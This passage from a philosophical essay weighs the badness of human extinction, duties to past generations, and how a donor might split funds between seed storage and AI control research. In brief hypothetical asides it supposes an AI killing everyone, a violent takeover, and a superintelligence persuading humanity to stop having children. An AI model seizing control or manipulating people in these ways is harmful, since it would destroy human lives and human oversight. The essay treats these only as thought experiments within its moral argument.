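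On his assumptions, people who received the treatment would have a life expectancy of 1,400 years, and about 70% of them would still be alive 500 years later. Someone who counts only existing people would then have good reason to care about 2526, because many of those people would still be alive. The donor's seeds would probably be obsolete by then, but limits on political power would become much more valuable, because the people they protect now could otherwise spend centuries under a dictator. If superintelligence never arrives, nobody alive today will live to 2526, so neither the seeds nor the limits can help them then.

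### Dying out and no longer existing

People who agree that it would be terrible if AI killed everyone can still disagree about how much of the harm lies in the deaths themselves and how much in the fact that no humans would exist afterwards. In a passage that The New York Review of Books repeats, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history.

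For a clearer test, suppose a superintelligence killed nobody but convinced everyone, with honest arguments, not to have children, and the last human died peacefully 120 years later. If extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early death it involves, nothing bad would have happened. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, would have disagreed, since he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

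Sidgwick was thinking of lost happiness, which depends on how many people would have lived, but some other losses don't depend on numbers. If humans are the only beings that can act for moral reasons, their extinction would remove morality from the universe. It would also leave science unfinished and paintings with nobody to look at them. A lasting population of a few million could prevent these losses. They are therefore a reason to build refuges, archives and seed stores that would help survivors recover, but they give little reason to fill the galaxy with people.

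A few philosophers think the world would be better without humans. David Benatar argues that a life always contains pain, whereas the absence of a life harms nobody. But he thinks the only acceptable way for humans to die out is to stop having children, so he would condemn an AI system that killed people. Nearly everyone in this debate therefore has a reason to prevent a violent takeover, but they would disagree about a record on the Moon that might help another species bring humans back. Sidgwick could welcome the record and Benatar could hope it is never found, while someone who cares only about how people die could be indifferent to it.

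Extinction may also be worse than other disasters for the people who face it. Survivors of a war or a plague can take comfort in knowing that humanity will continue. The narrator of Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) has no such comfort, and he grieves for poetry, science and music as well as for his friends. If Scheffler is right that people in an infertile world would despair, that added despair counts against extinction even for someone who sees nothing wrong with an empty planet.

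### Debts to the past

Some reasons for planning come from our relationship to earlier generations. Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and those not yet born. Scheffler similarly sees traditions as practices meant to preserve what people value beyond any one lifetime. People who take part in a tradition can think of themselves as looking after something for their successors.

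The donor's seeds are an unusually good example of this idea. Farmers spent some ten thousand years breeding the crops that people eat today. Nobody can do anything for those farmers in return, but people can still preserve the crops they bred. During the siege of Leningrad, several scientists at Nikolai Vavilov's plant institute starved to death while guarding stocks of edible seeds, without any forecast of how many people the collection would eventually feed.

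A duty of this kind depends less on the probability of survival than an expected value does. A librarian who looks after rare books during a war has done the job properly even if a bomb later destroys the library. If the donor has a duty to preserve the seeds, a 50% chance of AI catastrophe doesn't cut the duty in half. A near-certain catastrophe would weaken it, though, because preserving something for successors makes little sense if there will be none. Whether AI systems could be those successors is a separate question. Scheffler thinks a new species of non-human persons might be some consolation, depending on how its history related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem just as good.

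The main objection is that the dead can no longer gain or lose anything. One reply is that people's wishes can still matter after they die, which is why we respect wills. The philosopher Günther Anders went further and wrote that human extinction would be a second death for everyone who has already died, since nobody would be left to remember them. But many of the dead hoped that their descendants would preserve slavery or conquer their neighbours, so the living need reasons other than the wishes of the dead to decide which undertakings deserve to continue.

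This kind of duty also covers only some projects. It supports preserving seeds, languages and archives, and finishing scientific work that earlier generations began. It doesn't clearly support rules for settling space, which few of the dead were working towards. Keeping AI under human control is an equally new aim, but a violent takeover could destroy everything earlier generations left behind, so someone who feels this duty has a reason to fund AI control research as well as seed storage. The duty doesn't determine how the donor should divide the million dollars, and it may require only that each generation hands things on to the next. In that case, a store that needs new seeds every few decades would fulfil it as well as one built to stay shut until 2526.
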